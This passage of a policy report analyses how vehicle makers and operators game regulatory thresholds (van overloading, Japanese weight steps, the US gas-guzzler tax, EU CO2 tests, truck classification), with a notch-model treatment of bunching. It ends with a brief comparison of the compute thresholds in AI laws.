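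The nine-in-ten overloading rate covers only the vans the agency weighed, which were fewer than one in a thousand of the more than 3.2 million on the register. Examiners have good reason to pick vans that sag, so the rate may not hold for British vans in general. Between the two years, the overloaded share rose, but the number of overloaded vans fell from about 2,800 to about 2,100 because officers weighed fewer vans. They may have chosen those vans more carefully, which would explain the higher share.

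Other checks have produced lower figures. UK Haulier reports that DVSA examined 21 vans in a two-day operation on the M1 motorway and found nine overweight. One, loaded with temporary fencing, was 21% over its limit. DVSA's *What our new Light Goods Vehicle strategy means for you* (2025) reports that the agency checks about 20,000 light goods vehicles a year and that more than half of the checks lead to enforcement action. But that half includes serious defects and insecure loads as well as overloading, and the agency targets trades it considers risky. None of these figures shows what share of all vans are overloaded, or how many drivers overloaded their vans on purpose rather than, for example, by misjudging the weight of a pallet of bricks.

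Prosecutions are much rarer than checks. Trans.info's *Van overloading dominates UK prosecutions; offences rise sharply* counts 448 light goods vehicle offences that DVSA reported for prosecution in 2024/25, of which about two-thirds, or roughly 300, were for overloading.

A few of the prosecutions provide stronger evidence of intent than anything in the history of the Excursion or the PT Cruiser. In December 2019 a DVSA examiner stopped a 3.5-tonne van carrying milk for coffee shops and other retailers. It weighed 5.4 tonnes even after the driver had made some of the deliveries. The investigation that followed, which the agency describes in the Institute of Transport Administration's *DVSA enforcement update* (2026), found that several operators routinely used overloaded vans for loads that needed a lorry. This let them avoid operator licensing, limits on drivers' hours and stricter maintenance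 standards. They changed routes, watched enforcement sites and sometimes moved loads between vehicles to get past roadside checks. The courts found that overloading was part of the operators' business model, and 27 cases against three linked operators led to more than £1.8 million in fines and costs, subject to appeal.

Manchester Dairy, a milk distributor, pleaded guilty in 2020 and had to pay nearly £34,000. According to UK Haulier, its vans had modified suspension to disguise their weight. This design change had no plausible purpose except to get round the limit, though the vans' manufacturer had nothing to do with it.

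Fines did not always stop the practice. A court fined another distributor, Starling Distribution Services, £204,660 in August 2023. DVSA officers later stopped three more of its vans, and the heaviest weighed 5,040 kg, 44% over the limit. If that van weighed 2,200 kg empty, its load was more than twice the legal maximum and would have taken three legal trips to move. Motor Transport reports that the company received a further fine of £759,000, the largest ever in a DVSA prosecution for overloading.

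## How large is the response to a cut-off, and what determines it?

Some manufacturers redesign a vehicle to escape a threshold, and others accept the extra burden. The choice depends on how much that burden would cost the firm and how much profit it would lose by changing the product. Combining the two algebraically gives the largest change a firm will make to escape the threshold.

### The basic notch model

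Let x be the quantity a rule measures, such as weight, and T the threshold. Without the rule, a firm would choose the value x* that earns it the most profit. Suppose x* lies above T, and any design above T costs the firm a fixed amount F, such as a tax. The firm can keep x* and pay F, or move to T and avoid F. It has no reason to go below T, because that would give up more profit without saving any more than F.

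Profit near the best design usually looks like the top of a hill, so a parabola describes it fairly well:

profit(x) = profit(x*) − (k/2)(x − x*)²

The curvature k measures how steeply profit falls as the design moves away from x*. Moving to T therefore costs the firm (k/2)(x* − T)², and the firm moves if this is less than F:

(k/2)(x* − T)² < F

x* − T < √(2F/k)

So √(2F/k) is the furthest the firm will move. If all firms had the same k, every product whose best design is above the line by less than that distance would end up exactly on the line, leaving the range just above it empty.

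A Japanese subsidy supplies realistic numbers. From 2009, buyers received $1,000 if their car met a fuel-economy target, and heavier cars had lower targets. Ito and Sallee (2014), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, a working paper that a journal published in 2018, studied how makers redesigned 675 models between 2008 and 2012. They estimated that moving a car's weight 100 kg away from its best value cost the maker and buyer about $1,621 between them. Here the favourable side of the line is the heavier one, but the algebra is the same. With weight in units of 100 kg, k/2 is 1,621 and F is 1,000:

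√(1,000 ÷ 1,621) ≈ 0.79, or 79 kg

Suppose a car would qualify for a $1,000 subsidy if it were heavy enough for the next, lower target. Adding 70 kg would cost about $794, which is less than the subsidy, but adding 90 kg would cost about $1,313, which is more. Adding 10 kg would cost only $16, because the cost is small near the weight the firm would otherwise choose and rises faster as the car moves further from it. A firm just on the wrong side of a cut-off therefore has much to gain from a small change.

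Firms move further when the burden is larger, but the distance grows only with the square root of the burden. Quadrupling the subsidy from $1,000 to $4,000 would only double the distance, to 157 kg. Firms also move further when the profit curve is flatter. If a 100 kg change cost a quarter as much, the $1,000 subsidy would also justify adding up to 157 kg.

The response also depends on how precisely makers can control x. If a maker can't hit a target weight exactly and aims 20 kg past the line to be safe, changing a car's weight is worthwhile only if the car starts within 59 kg of the line, instead of 79 kg. The cars that move also end up scattered over a range of weights, so the bunching is harder to see.

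The size of the response depends partly on sales, because some engineering costs the same however many cars a firm sells. If a redesign costs $1 million, that is $100 a car for a model that sells 10,000 but $2,000 a car for one that sells 500. A subsidy of $1,000 a car would not persuade the maker of the second model to redesign it.

### How economists identify bunching

Nobody can observe x*, the car a manufacturer would have built without the rule, so economists estimate how the whole market would have looked without the cut-off and compare that with the actual market. Ito and Sallee did this for Japan's fuel-economy standards, which are attribute-based, meaning their strictness varies with a feature of the car, in this case its weight. The target falls in steps as weight rises. Under the older of the two standards they studied, it dropped from 13 to 10.5 km per litre at 1,520 kg, so adding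 a few kilograms to a car just below that weight could lower its target by almost a fifth.

Ito and Sallee sorted the models sold from 2001 to 2008 into bins 10 kg wide and counted the models in each. They then fitted a smooth curve to the counts, leaving out the bins at the thresholds. The height of the curve at a threshold estimates how many models would have been there without the threshold, and any models above that number are the excess.

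This first curve is slightly too low, because the extra models at a threshold would otherwise have had other weights. Ito and Sallee assumed that these models came from the step just below, since the rule rewards added weight. They raised the curve over that step until its total matched the actual number of models, then measured the excess again. Where the actual number of models falls below the curve also shows where the extra models came from, and so how much weight the makers added.

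At 1,520 kg, the data contain about 389 models, 3.75 times the roughly 104 that the curve implies. Across all ten thresholds, including three for very small "kei" cars, the excess is about 1,040 of roughly 10,500 entries in the data. Ito and Sallee's main finding, that manufacturers made about 10% of models heavier because of the rule, is based on this excess. They estimate the average increase at 110 kg. *Size-based standards incentivize automakers to increase size of cars, study finds* (High, 2018), a University of Chicago news release, reports the same two figures from the published version.

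The clusters are hard to explain by engineering, because they moved to the new thresholds when Japan introduced a standard in 2009 with thresholds at different weights. Kei cars provide further evidence. Their targets barely change with weight, and most of those that gained the 2009 subsidy became more efficient and slightly lighter, while most larger cars that gained it became heavier.

The 10% figure is more secure than the 110 kg. With about 104 models in every 10 kg, all 285 extra models at 1,520 kg could have come from the 27 kg or so just below the threshold, with an average increase of only about 14 kg. But that would have left an obvious gap there, and the data show none. Ito and Sallee therefore allow the extra models to come from anywhere in the 250 kg step, which gives an average increase of 115 kg at this threshold. The lack of a gap is also a reason for caution about the simple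 notch model. Cars evidently differ in how much they cost to change, so some stay just below a threshold while others gain much more weight to reach it.

Blomquist, Newey and colleagues prove a more general version of this problem for income tax in *On Bunching and Identification of the Taxable Income Elasticity*. Researchers cannot tell from the amount of bunching how strongly people respond to the tax unless they assume something about how incomes would be distributed without it. A large amount of bunching could mean that many people were already close to the cut-off and barely moved, or that fewer people moved a long way.

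### The safety cost of heavier cars

Extra weight protects the people inside a car but endangers everyone else on the road. Using a published estimate of how weight affects deaths, Ito and Sallee roughly calculate that an extra 110 kg raises the chance of a car being involved in a fatality by about 0.022 percentage points over its life. They value a life at $9.3 million, so the expected cost is about $2,026 for each car made heavier. If a tenth of the roughly 5 million new cars sold in Japan each year are made heavier, the total cost is about $1.0 billion a year, and each year's cars will be involved in just over 100 extra deaths over their lifetimes.

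These figures could easily be far off. They depend on the 110 kg estimate, and they treat 10% of models as 10% of sales, although the data do not include sales. In an earlier draft, Ito and Sallee put the cost at $1,500 per affected car and $700 million a year. Still, it seems clear that a rule meant to save fuel gave makers a reason to build heavier cars, which use more fuel and do more harm in a crash.

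### The US gas-guzzler tax

The United States taxes passenger cars with poor fuel economy, and the tax rises in steps. Since 1991 it has started at $1,000 for cars rated below 22.5 miles per gallon (mpg). A car rated at 14.5 mpg owes $4,500, while one rated at 14.4 owes $5,400. In the working paper *Car Notches*, which a journal published in 2012, Sallee and Slemrod (2010) looked for bunching at these steps.

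They compared ratings ending in .4 with ratings ending in .5, because every step in the tax falls at a rating ending in .5. If manufacturers ignored the tax, the two endings should be about equally common. Among the cars taxed between 1991 and 2009, 99 had ratings ending in .4 and 150 had ratings ending in .5. If both endings were equally likely, at least 150 of these 249 cars would have ratings ending in .5 only about seven times in 10,000.

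The bunching was greater at 22.5 mpg, where a car escapes the tax entirely. Sallee and Slemrod fitted a smooth curve to the ratings of cars from 1998 to 2007. It implied that 57% of the models within 1 mpg of the line should have been above it, and the actual share was 82%. If the difference consists of cars that crossed from just below, then about a quarter of the models in this range moved, or roughly 58% of those that would otherwise have paid. (The working paper says that more than two-thirds of the models in the range moved, but its own percentages don't support that.)

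Sallee and Slemrod also looked for the same pattern where the tax gave no reason for it. They found no bunching at .5 among cars too efficient to pay the tax, or among exempt light trucks with the same fuel economy as the taxed cars. As in Japan, the cars on sale changed when the government moved the line. When it raised the top line from 15 mpg in 1980 to 17, 18.5 and then 19 over the next three years, most of the cars that would have fallen just short of each new line disappeared from the market.

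Manufacturers have several ways to gain the last tenth of a mile per gallon. They settle the engine and body years in advance, but they test a prototype a few months before production and can still fit lighter parts, different tyres or a panel that smooths the airflow underneath. Some manual cars have a device that forces the driver to shift from first gear straight to fourth at certain speeds, and many enthusiasts believe makers fit it to reduce the tax. These changes raise fuel economy in discrete steps, which may be why Sallee and Slemrod found extra cars with ratings ending in .6 as well as .5.

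Sallee and Slemrod found that cars with higher sales were more likely to be on the favourable side of a step. A tenfold increase in sales went with an increase of about 10 percentage points in that probability, as the notch model would predict if a redesign has a fixed cost. Their evidence that larger tax steps lead to more bunching is weaker. Among cars that paid some tax, bunching was not clearly greater at the more expensive steps. They did find more when they included the 22.5 mpg line, but a car that crosses it also loses the official label of gas guzzler, which may matter as much to the maker as avoiding the $1,000 tax.

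The result may be weak partly because the steps differ too little, ranging from $300 to $1,300. Under the square-root formula, firms would move only about twice as far for the largest step as for the smallest. The cars also differ, since the least fuel-efficient ones are mostly expensive sports and luxury models with few sales, and their buyers may not care about a few hundred dollars.

A cut-off can affect designs even if no tax depends on it. The fuel-economy label on a new American car shows whole numbers, so a car that achieves 29.49 mpg is listed at 29 and one that achieves 29.50 at 30. Of 1,424 models close to a rounding cut-off for highway driving, 791 were just above it, compared with 712 expected by chance. For city driving, 742 of 1,382 were just above. Chrysler, Ford and General Motors had a larger share of their nearby models above the cut-off than their rivals did, at 64% in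 the city ratings.

Manufacturers can react quickly to a cut-off. In March 2007 Canada announced a stepped system of taxes and rebates, apparently to the industry's surprise. By the 2008 model year, 41 models had moved into a more favourable tax or rebate band and only five into a worse one. Among models that had been close to a better band and whose fuel economy changed, 26 ended up just inside it and three just short of it.

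The American response was in one respect more benign than the Japanese one, since a car that goes from 14.4 to 14.5 mpg does use a little less fuel, but it is a wasteful way to save fuel. On average, the gas-guzzler tax falls by about $800 for each extra mile per gallon. A maker that gains $800 by adding only a tenth of a mile per gallon earns $8,000 per mile per gallon, so it may spend far more than the fuel saving is worth. Valuing each mile per gallon at $800, Sallee and Slemrod estimated that these late adjustments caused a net loss of $10.50 for every car in the taxed range. Under a smooth tax, the same adjustments would have produced a gain of $2.70 per car.

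### How many observations does the method need?

The relevant number is how many products are near the cut-off. Sallee and Slemrod's data covered 1,221 taxed models from 1991 to 2009, but their main test used only the 249 within a tenth of a mile per gallon of a step in the tax.

The number of products needed depends on how uneven the split is. Suppose that, without gaming, half of the nearby products would fall on each side of the line, and that a researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting a departure from this at the usual 5% significance level. If the true share on the favourable side is 60%, the researcher needs about 190 products near the line, using the standard formula. For a 55% share, the number is about 780, and for a 75% share it is only about 30.

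Estimating the size of the response takes more data than detecting it, because fitting the smooth curve requires many products away from the threshold as well as near it. Japan's market had between 1,100 and 1,700 model versions a year, and Ito and Sallee pooled several years. Even so, some of their estimates are too noisy to use. At the 980 kg threshold in the new standard, for example, they estimated an excess of about five ordinary cars, with a standard error of six.

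Pooling years also creates a problem, because a vehicle model that stays on sale for five years does not represent five independent decisions. Marx (2018), in *Dynamic Bunching Estimation with Panel Data*, shows that such repetition can cause errors in the standard methods, which detected bunching too often in simulations with household incomes and overstated it in data on charities. Sallee and Slemrod checked for the problem by dropping repeated entries for the same engine and found similar results. A researcher with only a few dozen products has less data for such checks and would do better to look for a cluster that moves when the cut-off moves.

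### Gaming the measurement

Bunching methods don't work if a rule has no cut-off for products to gather at. The European Union's CO2 standard sets no cut-off for individual cars. Each manufacturer has to meet an average for its whole fleet, so every gram it takes off a car's official figure helps. In *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, Reynaert and Sallee (2019; journal version 2021) detected gaming by comparing the official figures with independent ones.

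The official figures came from a laboratory test in which a professional driver ran the car on rollers. For fuel use on the road, which determines CO2 emissions, Reynaert and Sallee turned to a Dutch fuel-card company. Its customers swiped a card when they bought fuel and typed in the distance on the car's odometer. After discarding unreliable entries, Reynaert and Sallee had 24 million refuelling records from 266,000 drivers. They calculated the gap as a percentage of the official figure:

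gap = (fuel use on the road − fuel use in the test) ÷ fuel use in the test

A car that uses 4 litres per 100 km in the official test and 6 on the road has a gap of 50% between test and road fuel use. The average gap was about 12% for models from the late 1990s and almost 55% for those released in 2014. Between the 2006 and 2014 models, fuel use in the test fell from 6.2 litres to less than 4. Fuel use on the road fell much more slowly, from 6.5 litres for 2008 models to 5.9 for 2014 models. Reynaert and Sallee concluded that about 65% of the measured improvement since the policy began was false.

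According to press and industry accounts, manufacturers removed side mirrors and optional equipment from test cars, taped over the seams in the bodywork and over-inflated the tyres. The testing companies depended on the manufacturers for their income, and EU rules did not expressly forbid modified test cars. Much of this therefore involved real test results from cars in a condition nobody would drive, rather than false numbers written on a form.

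The case that the CO2 policy caused the growing gap rests mainly on timing. When the EU announced its standard in 2007, no manufacturer met it, and fines on their existing fleets would have averaged €1,250 per car. Soon afterwards, the gap grew quickly at all ten brands with the most data. But the standard applied to every manufacturer, so there was no unaffected group for comparison. Most of the drivers had company cars and did not pay for their fuel, so they may have driven less economically than other people. That could inflate the gap in every year, but it would explain the increase only if drivers of newer models had become steadily more wasteful. When Reynaert and Sallee allowed for the season, distance driven, model and age of the car, the gap still grew by about 34 percentage points.

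The European response was broader than the one in Japan, where about 90% of models stayed as they were. A car in the middle of a Japanese weight step gained nothing from a few extra kilograms, whereas a European manufacturer could benefit from a better test result on any car it sold. Taping over a seam for a test is also much cheaper than redesigning a car and doesn't make the car on sale any less attractive, so the profit curve in the notch model is almost flat.

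Car buyers may even have gained from the gaming. In Reynaert and Sallee's simulations, it reduced manufacturers' compliance costs and lowered car prices by more than enough to compensate buyers for the misleading fuel figures. The environmental loss was larger than the official figures suggested because some of the reported emission cuts never happened. At $40 per ton of carbon, those missing cuts would have been worth about $1.2 billion a year across Europe between 2010 and 2014.

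## Which changes to vehicle rules reduced the gaming, and which only moved it?

After NHTSA raised the ceiling of its fuel-economy standards from 6,000 to 8,500 pounds, several large vans and SUVs were rated at 8,600. A reform can stop manufacturers from avoiding a rule at one limit but still let them avoid it at a higher one, so judging the reform depends as much on the vehicles they build afterwards as on the text of the new rule.

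### Bringing heavy SUVs into the standards

In 2000 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) created the medium-duty passenger vehicle category for its emission standards. It covers vehicles between 8,500 and 10,000 pounds designed mainly to carry people. This includes large SUVs but excludes work trucks, such as pickups with an open bed at least six feet long. The emission standards applied to these SUVs from the 2004 model year. NHTSA adopted the category for its fuel economy standards from 2011. *The Safer Affordable Fuel-Efficient (SAFE) Vehicles Rule III*, NHTSA's 2025 proposal to overhaul those standards, still includes the category.

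A manufacturer can no longer exempt an SUV from the standards by raising its weight rating by 100 pounds. The rating would have to exceed 10,000 pounds, and above that level business customers face the federal safety rules for commercial vehicles. The six-foot bed threshold is also hard to game, because beds on full-size pickups usually measure about 5.5, 6.5 or 8 feet, so few are close to six feet, and SUVs have no open bed.

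The reform closed the gap in the law, but there is little evidence that it changed what manufacturers built. Ford dropped the Excursion after the 2005 model year and GM stopped making the Hummer H2 in 2009, both before the fuel-economy standards covered such vehicles. Petrol prices had risen sharply in those years, and GM went bankrupt in 2009. Heavy SUVs had also made up less than 1% of all SUVs, so covering them could save only a modest amount of fuel.

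### A slope instead of a step

Early US fuel-economy standards set one number for a manufacturer's car fleet, whatever the size of the cars. NHTSA now says this led manufacturers to make cars smaller and lighter, which increased the risk of injury or death for the people inside. In 2005 it proposed sorting light trucks into six size bands, each with its own target. That would have created an abrupt change in the target at the edge of every band, like the weight steps in Japan. The final rule used a continuous curve instead, and since 2011 both cars and light trucks have had targets that fall gradually as the vehicle's footprint grows.

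Footprint is the wheelbase (the distance between the front and rear axles) multiplied by the track width (the distance between the left and right wheels). A car with a 110-inch wheelbase and a 62-inch track has a footprint of about 47.4 square feet. One more inch of wheelbase makes it 47.8. If the target falls by 0.5 mpg per square foot, the extra inch lowers the target by about 0.2 mpg. Almost every car therefore gains a little from being bigger, without the large gain that a tiny change would bring at a notch.

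Whitefoot and Skerlos (2012), in *Design incentives to increase vehicle size*, estimated how strong that incentive was. They simulated competing manufacturers that could change a vehicle's dimensions, add fuel-saving technology, or give up some acceleration for better fuel economy. Nobody knew exactly how much buyers valued size and acceleration, so they tested a wide range of assumptions. Vehicles grew in 20 of the 21 scenarios, as Science & Enterprise reports. The exception assumed that buyers cared very little about size and a great deal about acceleration.

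In the other scenarios, average vehicle size rose by 2 to 32%, which reduced the expected gain in fuel economy by 1 to 4 mpg. Carbon dioxide emissions from one year's vehicles were 5 to 15% higher than with no change in size. The incentive to increase size was stronger for light trucks than for cars, so the size gap between them could widen and make crashes more dangerous.

These are predictions from a model, and the actual change was near the low end. By EPA's figures, the average footprint of new US vehicles grew by roughly 5% between the 2008 and 2021 model years, mostly because buyers switched from cars to SUVs and pickups. Some of that switch may be a response to the rules, since trucks had easier targets, but we can't tell how much from the average. Whitefoot and Skerlos suggest flattening the curve so that enlarging a vehicle lowers its target by less. A completely flat curve would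 bring back the old pressure to build small, light cars. The slope therefore replaced that pressure with an incentive to build larger vehicles, though this is probably a milder problem.

### Deciding what counts as a truck

The footprint standards kept separate curves for cars and trucks, so a vehicle still got a lower target if it was classified as a truck. In model year 2011, NHTSA moved the lighter two-wheel-drive SUVs into the car fleet. The Department of Energy counted nearly 1.1 million of them that year, or 9.4% of light-duty sales.

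The four-wheel-drive versions of the same SUVs could remain trucks if they passed four of five ground-clearance tests, which NHTSA wrote in the 1970s to identify vehicles that can drive off-road. Two tests require at least 20 cm of clearance under the body and 18 cm under the axles. The other three require that the vehicle can drive onto a slope of at least 28 degrees, cross one of at least 14 degrees and drive off one of at least 20 degrees without scraping. A manufacturer could therefore sell nearly the same family SUV in two versions, one legally a car and the other a truck.

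Meanwhile, NHTSA had made it easier for other vehicles to qualify as trucks by extending the flat-floor provision to folding seats in vehicles with at least three rows. The two-row PT Cruiser would not meet that condition, but many large family SUVs do. NHTSA now argues that a third row suggests a vehicle is meant for passengers rather than cargo. The provision made more sense in 1977, when passenger vans shared a chassis and suspension with cargo vans.

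Light trucks grew from 19.3% of the US light-duty market in 1975 to 64.7% in 2024. Their share had no clear trend just before 2010 but has risen steeply since. NHTSA accepts that several causes contributed, and buyers' preference for SUVs is an obvious one. The 2011 change partly worked. It took more than a million vehicles a year out of the truck fleet, but it left manufacturers a reason to sell four-wheel drive.

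NHTSA's best evidence that manufacturers design vehicles to barely qualify as trucks comes from the clearance tests. Among 2024 vehicles that passed exactly four of the five tests, 98.9% failed the one for approach angle, which requires 28 degrees at the front. Some had only 14 degrees. A low nose fails this test but saves fuel by reducing air resistance. NHTSA concluded that manufacturers had added the other clearance features for the "sole purpose" of getting these vehicles into the truck fleet.

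The figures don't fully support that conclusion. They show which test manufacturers skip, but not why their vehicles pass the other four. Many buyers like to sit high up, so manufacturers might build raised family cars with low noses even if the law treated cars and trucks alike. A cluster of models with just over 20 cm of clearance would be stronger evidence, especially if the same models sat lower in countries without the rule.

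### The 2026 reclassification

The December 2025 proposal would drop the axle test, which mainly penalised solid axles even though they work well off the road, and require a vehicle to pass all four remaining clearance tests. It would also remove the third-row route and add a "work factor", a weighted sum of the loads a vehicle can carry and tow that counts towing more heavily. S&P Global, a market research company, gives the proposed minimum work factor as 5,500 pounds. It expects that some versions of the Chevrolet Tahoe and Ford Expedition could still be classified as trucks, while the Ford Explorer and Hyundai Palisade probably could not.

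NHTSA's final rule, *The Safer Affordable Fuel-Efficient (SAFE) Vehicles Rule III* (2026), includes new classification rules and took effect at the end of November 2026. The new classes apply from the 2030 model year, two years later than NHTSA had proposed, according to the Korean news report *美 'SUV 룰'이 바뀐다…현대차, 규제 완화 속 새 변수* (송, 2026). The US government expects the share of vehicles classed as cars to rise from about 30% to about 70%, with trucks making up the rest, although people will buy much the same vehicles.

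Reclassification lowers the average fuel economy of both fleets. Suppose a manufacturer sells 30 cars that travel 40 mpg, 50 crossovers (SUVs built like cars) that travel 32, and 20 pickups that travel 22. If the crossovers count as trucks, the car fleet averages 40 mpg and the truck fleet

70 ÷ (50/32 + 20/22) ≈ 28.3 mpg

If they count as cars, the truck fleet averages only 22 mpg, and the car fleet

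80 ÷ (30/40 + 50/32) ≈ 34.6 mpg

Both averages fall by about 6 mpg, though no vehicle has changed. NHTSA therefore redrew the target curves for the new fleets, and it lowered the overall standards in the same rule.

Even so, some manufacturers face a jump in their required average fuel economy. Two SUVs, the Tucson and the Santa Fe, make up about 40% of Hyundai's US sales. 송 reports that NHTSA's model puts Hyundai's required average at 34.9 mpg in 2029 and 38.5 in 2030, and the reclassification appears to explain most of the increase. The figures depend on NHTSA's forecast of what Hyundai will sell, but they suggest how much the truck label had lowered Hyundai's requirement.

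It is too early to say whether the new tests will work. Requiring all four should help, because manufacturers cannot skip the most expensive one. Manufacturers can adjust the work factor more easily. They declare a towing capacity, much as they declare a GVWR, and NHTSA notes that a towing package may be little more than wiring and a hitch. A vehicle must qualify in every configuration on sale, so a manufacturer with an SUV just below the cutoff could make the package standard. That would add real towing ability, but most buyers might never use it.

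### A cap on tax write-offs

The tax break for business vehicles above 6,000 pounds became much more valuable in 2003, when Congress raised the limit on immediate equipment write-offs for small businesses to $100,000. A firm could then deduct the whole price of most large SUVs in the year it bought them. In October 2004 Congress capped this write-off at $25,000 for SUVs of up to 14,000 pounds. It exempted pickups with a bed at least six feet long, the same length EPA had used.

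For an $80,000 SUV used only for business, the cap cut the first-year deduction by more than half. The firm could write off $25,000 at once and claim ordinary depreciation of 20% on the rest:

25,000 + 0.2 × 55,000 = $36,000

But the cap does not apply to bonus depreciation, a separate provision meant to encourage investment. When the bonus rate is 100%, the firm can again deduct all $80,000 in the first year. Congress set that rate for parts of 2010 and 2011, restored it from late 2017 to 2022, and made it permanent in July 2025 for vehicles bought after 19 January of that year.

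A vehicle just under 6,000 pounds at the same price gets a first-year deduction of only about $20,000. At the 21% corporate tax rate, the heavier vehicle's extra $60,000 deduction saves the firm $12,600 in first-year tax. Much of that saving is only deferred tax, since the firm can deduct the rest of the lighter vehicle's cost in later years, but the jump at 6,000 pounds is still large. Congress reduced the tax advantage in 2004 and later restored it by other means. Any effect on SUV sales in between would be hard to separate from the effect of rising petrol prices.

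### Europe's new fuel test

The EU began replacing its old laboratory test with the WLTP in September 2017, and the new test applied to all new cars a year later. It lasts 30 minutes instead of 20, reaches higher speeds, and takes better account of optional equipment. The EU introduced on-road tests around the same time, but these limit pollutants such as nitrogen oxides, not CO2, so they could not close the fuel gap by themselves.

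Since 2021, new cars have also had to record how much fuel they burn and how far they travel. In 2024 the European Commission, which collects these records, reported that petrol cars first registered in 2021 used about 24% more fuel than in the official test, and diesel cars about 18% more. In Reynaert and Sallee's Dutch data, the gap for 2014 models was almost 55%. The two datasets cover different drivers, and most of the Dutch drivers had company cars, but that alone probably doesn't explain such a large difference.

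The new test therefore worked only in part. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, found from German drivers' records that the gap for ordinary petrol and diesel cars grew again, from about 8% in 2018 to 14% in 2022. The gap was far larger for plug-in hybrids, which have both an engine and a battery that owners can charge. The Commission found that they emitted about 3.5 times as much CO2 on the road as the official figure, mainly because owners charged them much less than the test assumed.

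The changeover also briefly reversed the direction of the gaming. The EU planned to base its later CO2 targets on manufacturers' average results under the new test in 2020, so higher results that year would make the later targets easier to meet. In 2018 the Commission found that manufacturers were declaring values several percent higher than the tests had measured. Lawmakers responded by using the measured values as the starting point. They could act quickly because the Commission could compare the declared and measured values before the targets took effect.

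### New weight lines for European vans

In July 2026, the EU extended its driving-time and tachograph rules to vans with a maximum mass above 2.5 tonnes, but only those that carry goods across borders. Since 2022, firms that use such vans for hire have also needed an operator licence. Manufacturers can't easily get a large van under the new limit, because a van that weighs 2,200 kg with its driver could carry only 300 kg of goods at a maximum mass of 2,500 kg, compared with 1,300 kg at 3,500 kg.

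The 2.5-tonne limit should therefore lead to fewer redesigned vans than a cut to, say, 3.4 tonnes would have. But vans that stay within one country can still use the 3.5-tonne limit, so the change may move some of the advantage from international to domestic work. By December 2026 the rule had been in force for only five months, which is too short to judge its effect.

The 4.25-tonne licence exception deals with a different problem, the weight of batteries. A battery can weigh several hundred kilograms more than a diesel engine and its fuel, so an electric van rated at 3.5 tonnes can carry less than a diesel van with the same rating. A 2018 directive allowed EU countries to let people with a car licence drive alternative-fuel goods vehicles of up to 4.25 tonnes. The weight above 3.5 tonnes had to come entirely from the propulsion system, and the vehicle could not have more cargo capacity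 than the conventional version.

That condition makes the exception harder to game than a higher limit would be, because a manufacturer can't use the additional 750 kg to sell a van that carries more goods. But the exception creates another threshold at 4.25 tonnes, and there are no good figures yet on how many vans are close to it.

### What the US rollbacks did to the incentive

While NHTSA was tightening the definition of a truck, Congress removed most of the reason to meet it. Manufacturers that missed a fuel-economy standard used to pay a penalty for each tenth of a mile per gallon, multiplied by the number of vehicles. At $15 per tenth, a manufacturer that missed by 1 mpg on a million vehicles would owe

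10 × 1,000,000 × $15 = $150 million

The budget law of July 2025, which also made bonus depreciation permanent, set the fine for missing fuel-economy standards at $0. NPR's *The Trump administration weakens fuel efficiency standards for new cars* (2026) reports that the final rule then cut the average expected in 2031 from 50.4 to 34.9 mpg. EPA's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026) repealed all federal greenhouse-gas standards for vehicles, which had also been easier for trucks than for cars. E&E News' *Trump DOT sets stage for weaker truck fuel economy rules* reports that in August 2026 the Transportation Department revised its reading of fuel-economy law, which could allow weaker standards for working vehicles.

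In the notch model, the burden F that a manufacturer avoids by counting a vehicle as a truck is now close to zero, so the model predicts little further gaming of the line between cars and trucks. The fuel savings that the line was supposed to protect have also shrunk, so a drop in gaming would not mean the reform had succeeded. Existing designs will not change at once, because manufacturers plan vehicles years ahead and a later Congress could bring the penalty back.

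### How long the gaps stayed open

| Gap | Opened | Closed or narrowed | Years | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy SUVs outside the US light-vehicle emission standards | 1979 | 2004 | 25 | Closed in law, no evidence on designs |
| Heavy SUVs outside US fuel-economy standards | 1980 | 2011 | 31 | Closed in law, no evidence on designs |
| One fuel-economy target for cars of every size | 1978 | 2011 | 33 | Moved the problem |
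| Small two-wheel-drive SUVs counted as trucks | 1979 | 2011 | 32 | Worked in part |
| Family SUVs counted as trucks through clearance or seats | 1979 | 2030 | 51 | No evidence yet |
| Tax write-offs for heavy SUVs | 1984 | 2004 | 20 | Worked, then undone |
| Weak EU fuel test under the CO2 standard | 2007 | 2018 | 11 | Worked in part |
| International vans under 3.5 tonnes outside EU driving-time rules | 1986 | 2026 | 40 | No evidence yet |

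Regulators usually knew about a gap long before they closed it. NHTSA considered changing its definition of a truck in 2010 and again in 2012, when it foresaw that manufacturers might make "more deliberate redesign efforts" to qualify for a lower target. It decided to watch the market instead. The 2011 change affected 9.4% of sales, while the 2030 change will reclassify around 40% of the market. By the time of the later change, manufacturers had built their main products around the old definition, which made the gap much harder to close without also relaxing the standards.

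The more promising reforms made small changes to a product less useful for gaming the rules. It is hard to meet a requirement for a six-foot bed or a limit on cargo capacity without building a different vehicle, and hard to improve fuel records from the road by taping over a seam. Changing an existing threshold did less, unless the new one was far from existing products, as the 2.5-tonne limit is from large vans. Only Europe's fuel test has a clear before-and-after measurement, and regulators there also began to collect data that manufacturers could not produce in a laboratory.

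## What do AI laws count, and what changes at the line?

The first AI rule with a compute threshold was Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. It required developers to report to the US government on models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the threshold remained in use. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a comparison of AI laws by a Washington research institute, traces the threshold in most US state bills to the order and notes that EU negotiators also used it as a benchmark.

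The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 are already in force. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the main duties under Illinois's law start a year later.

| | EU | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main compute line | 10^25 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Other line | 10^23 operations, for basic duties | $500 million revenue, for heavier duties | Same as California | Same as California |
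| Deadline for reporting an incident | 2 to 15 days, under a voluntary code | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | No | From 2028 |
| Highest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is more | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |

### The EU's two lines

The AI Act regulates general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and which other companies can build into their products. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission set an indicative line for this category at 10^23 training operations, for models that can produce text, speech, images or video. A model with one billion parameters would reach it after about 17 trillion tokens of training data. The line is only indicative because the model must also be general, so one that can only transcribe speech falls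 outside the category even if its developer used 10^24 operations to train it.

The developer of a general-purpose model must write technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties.

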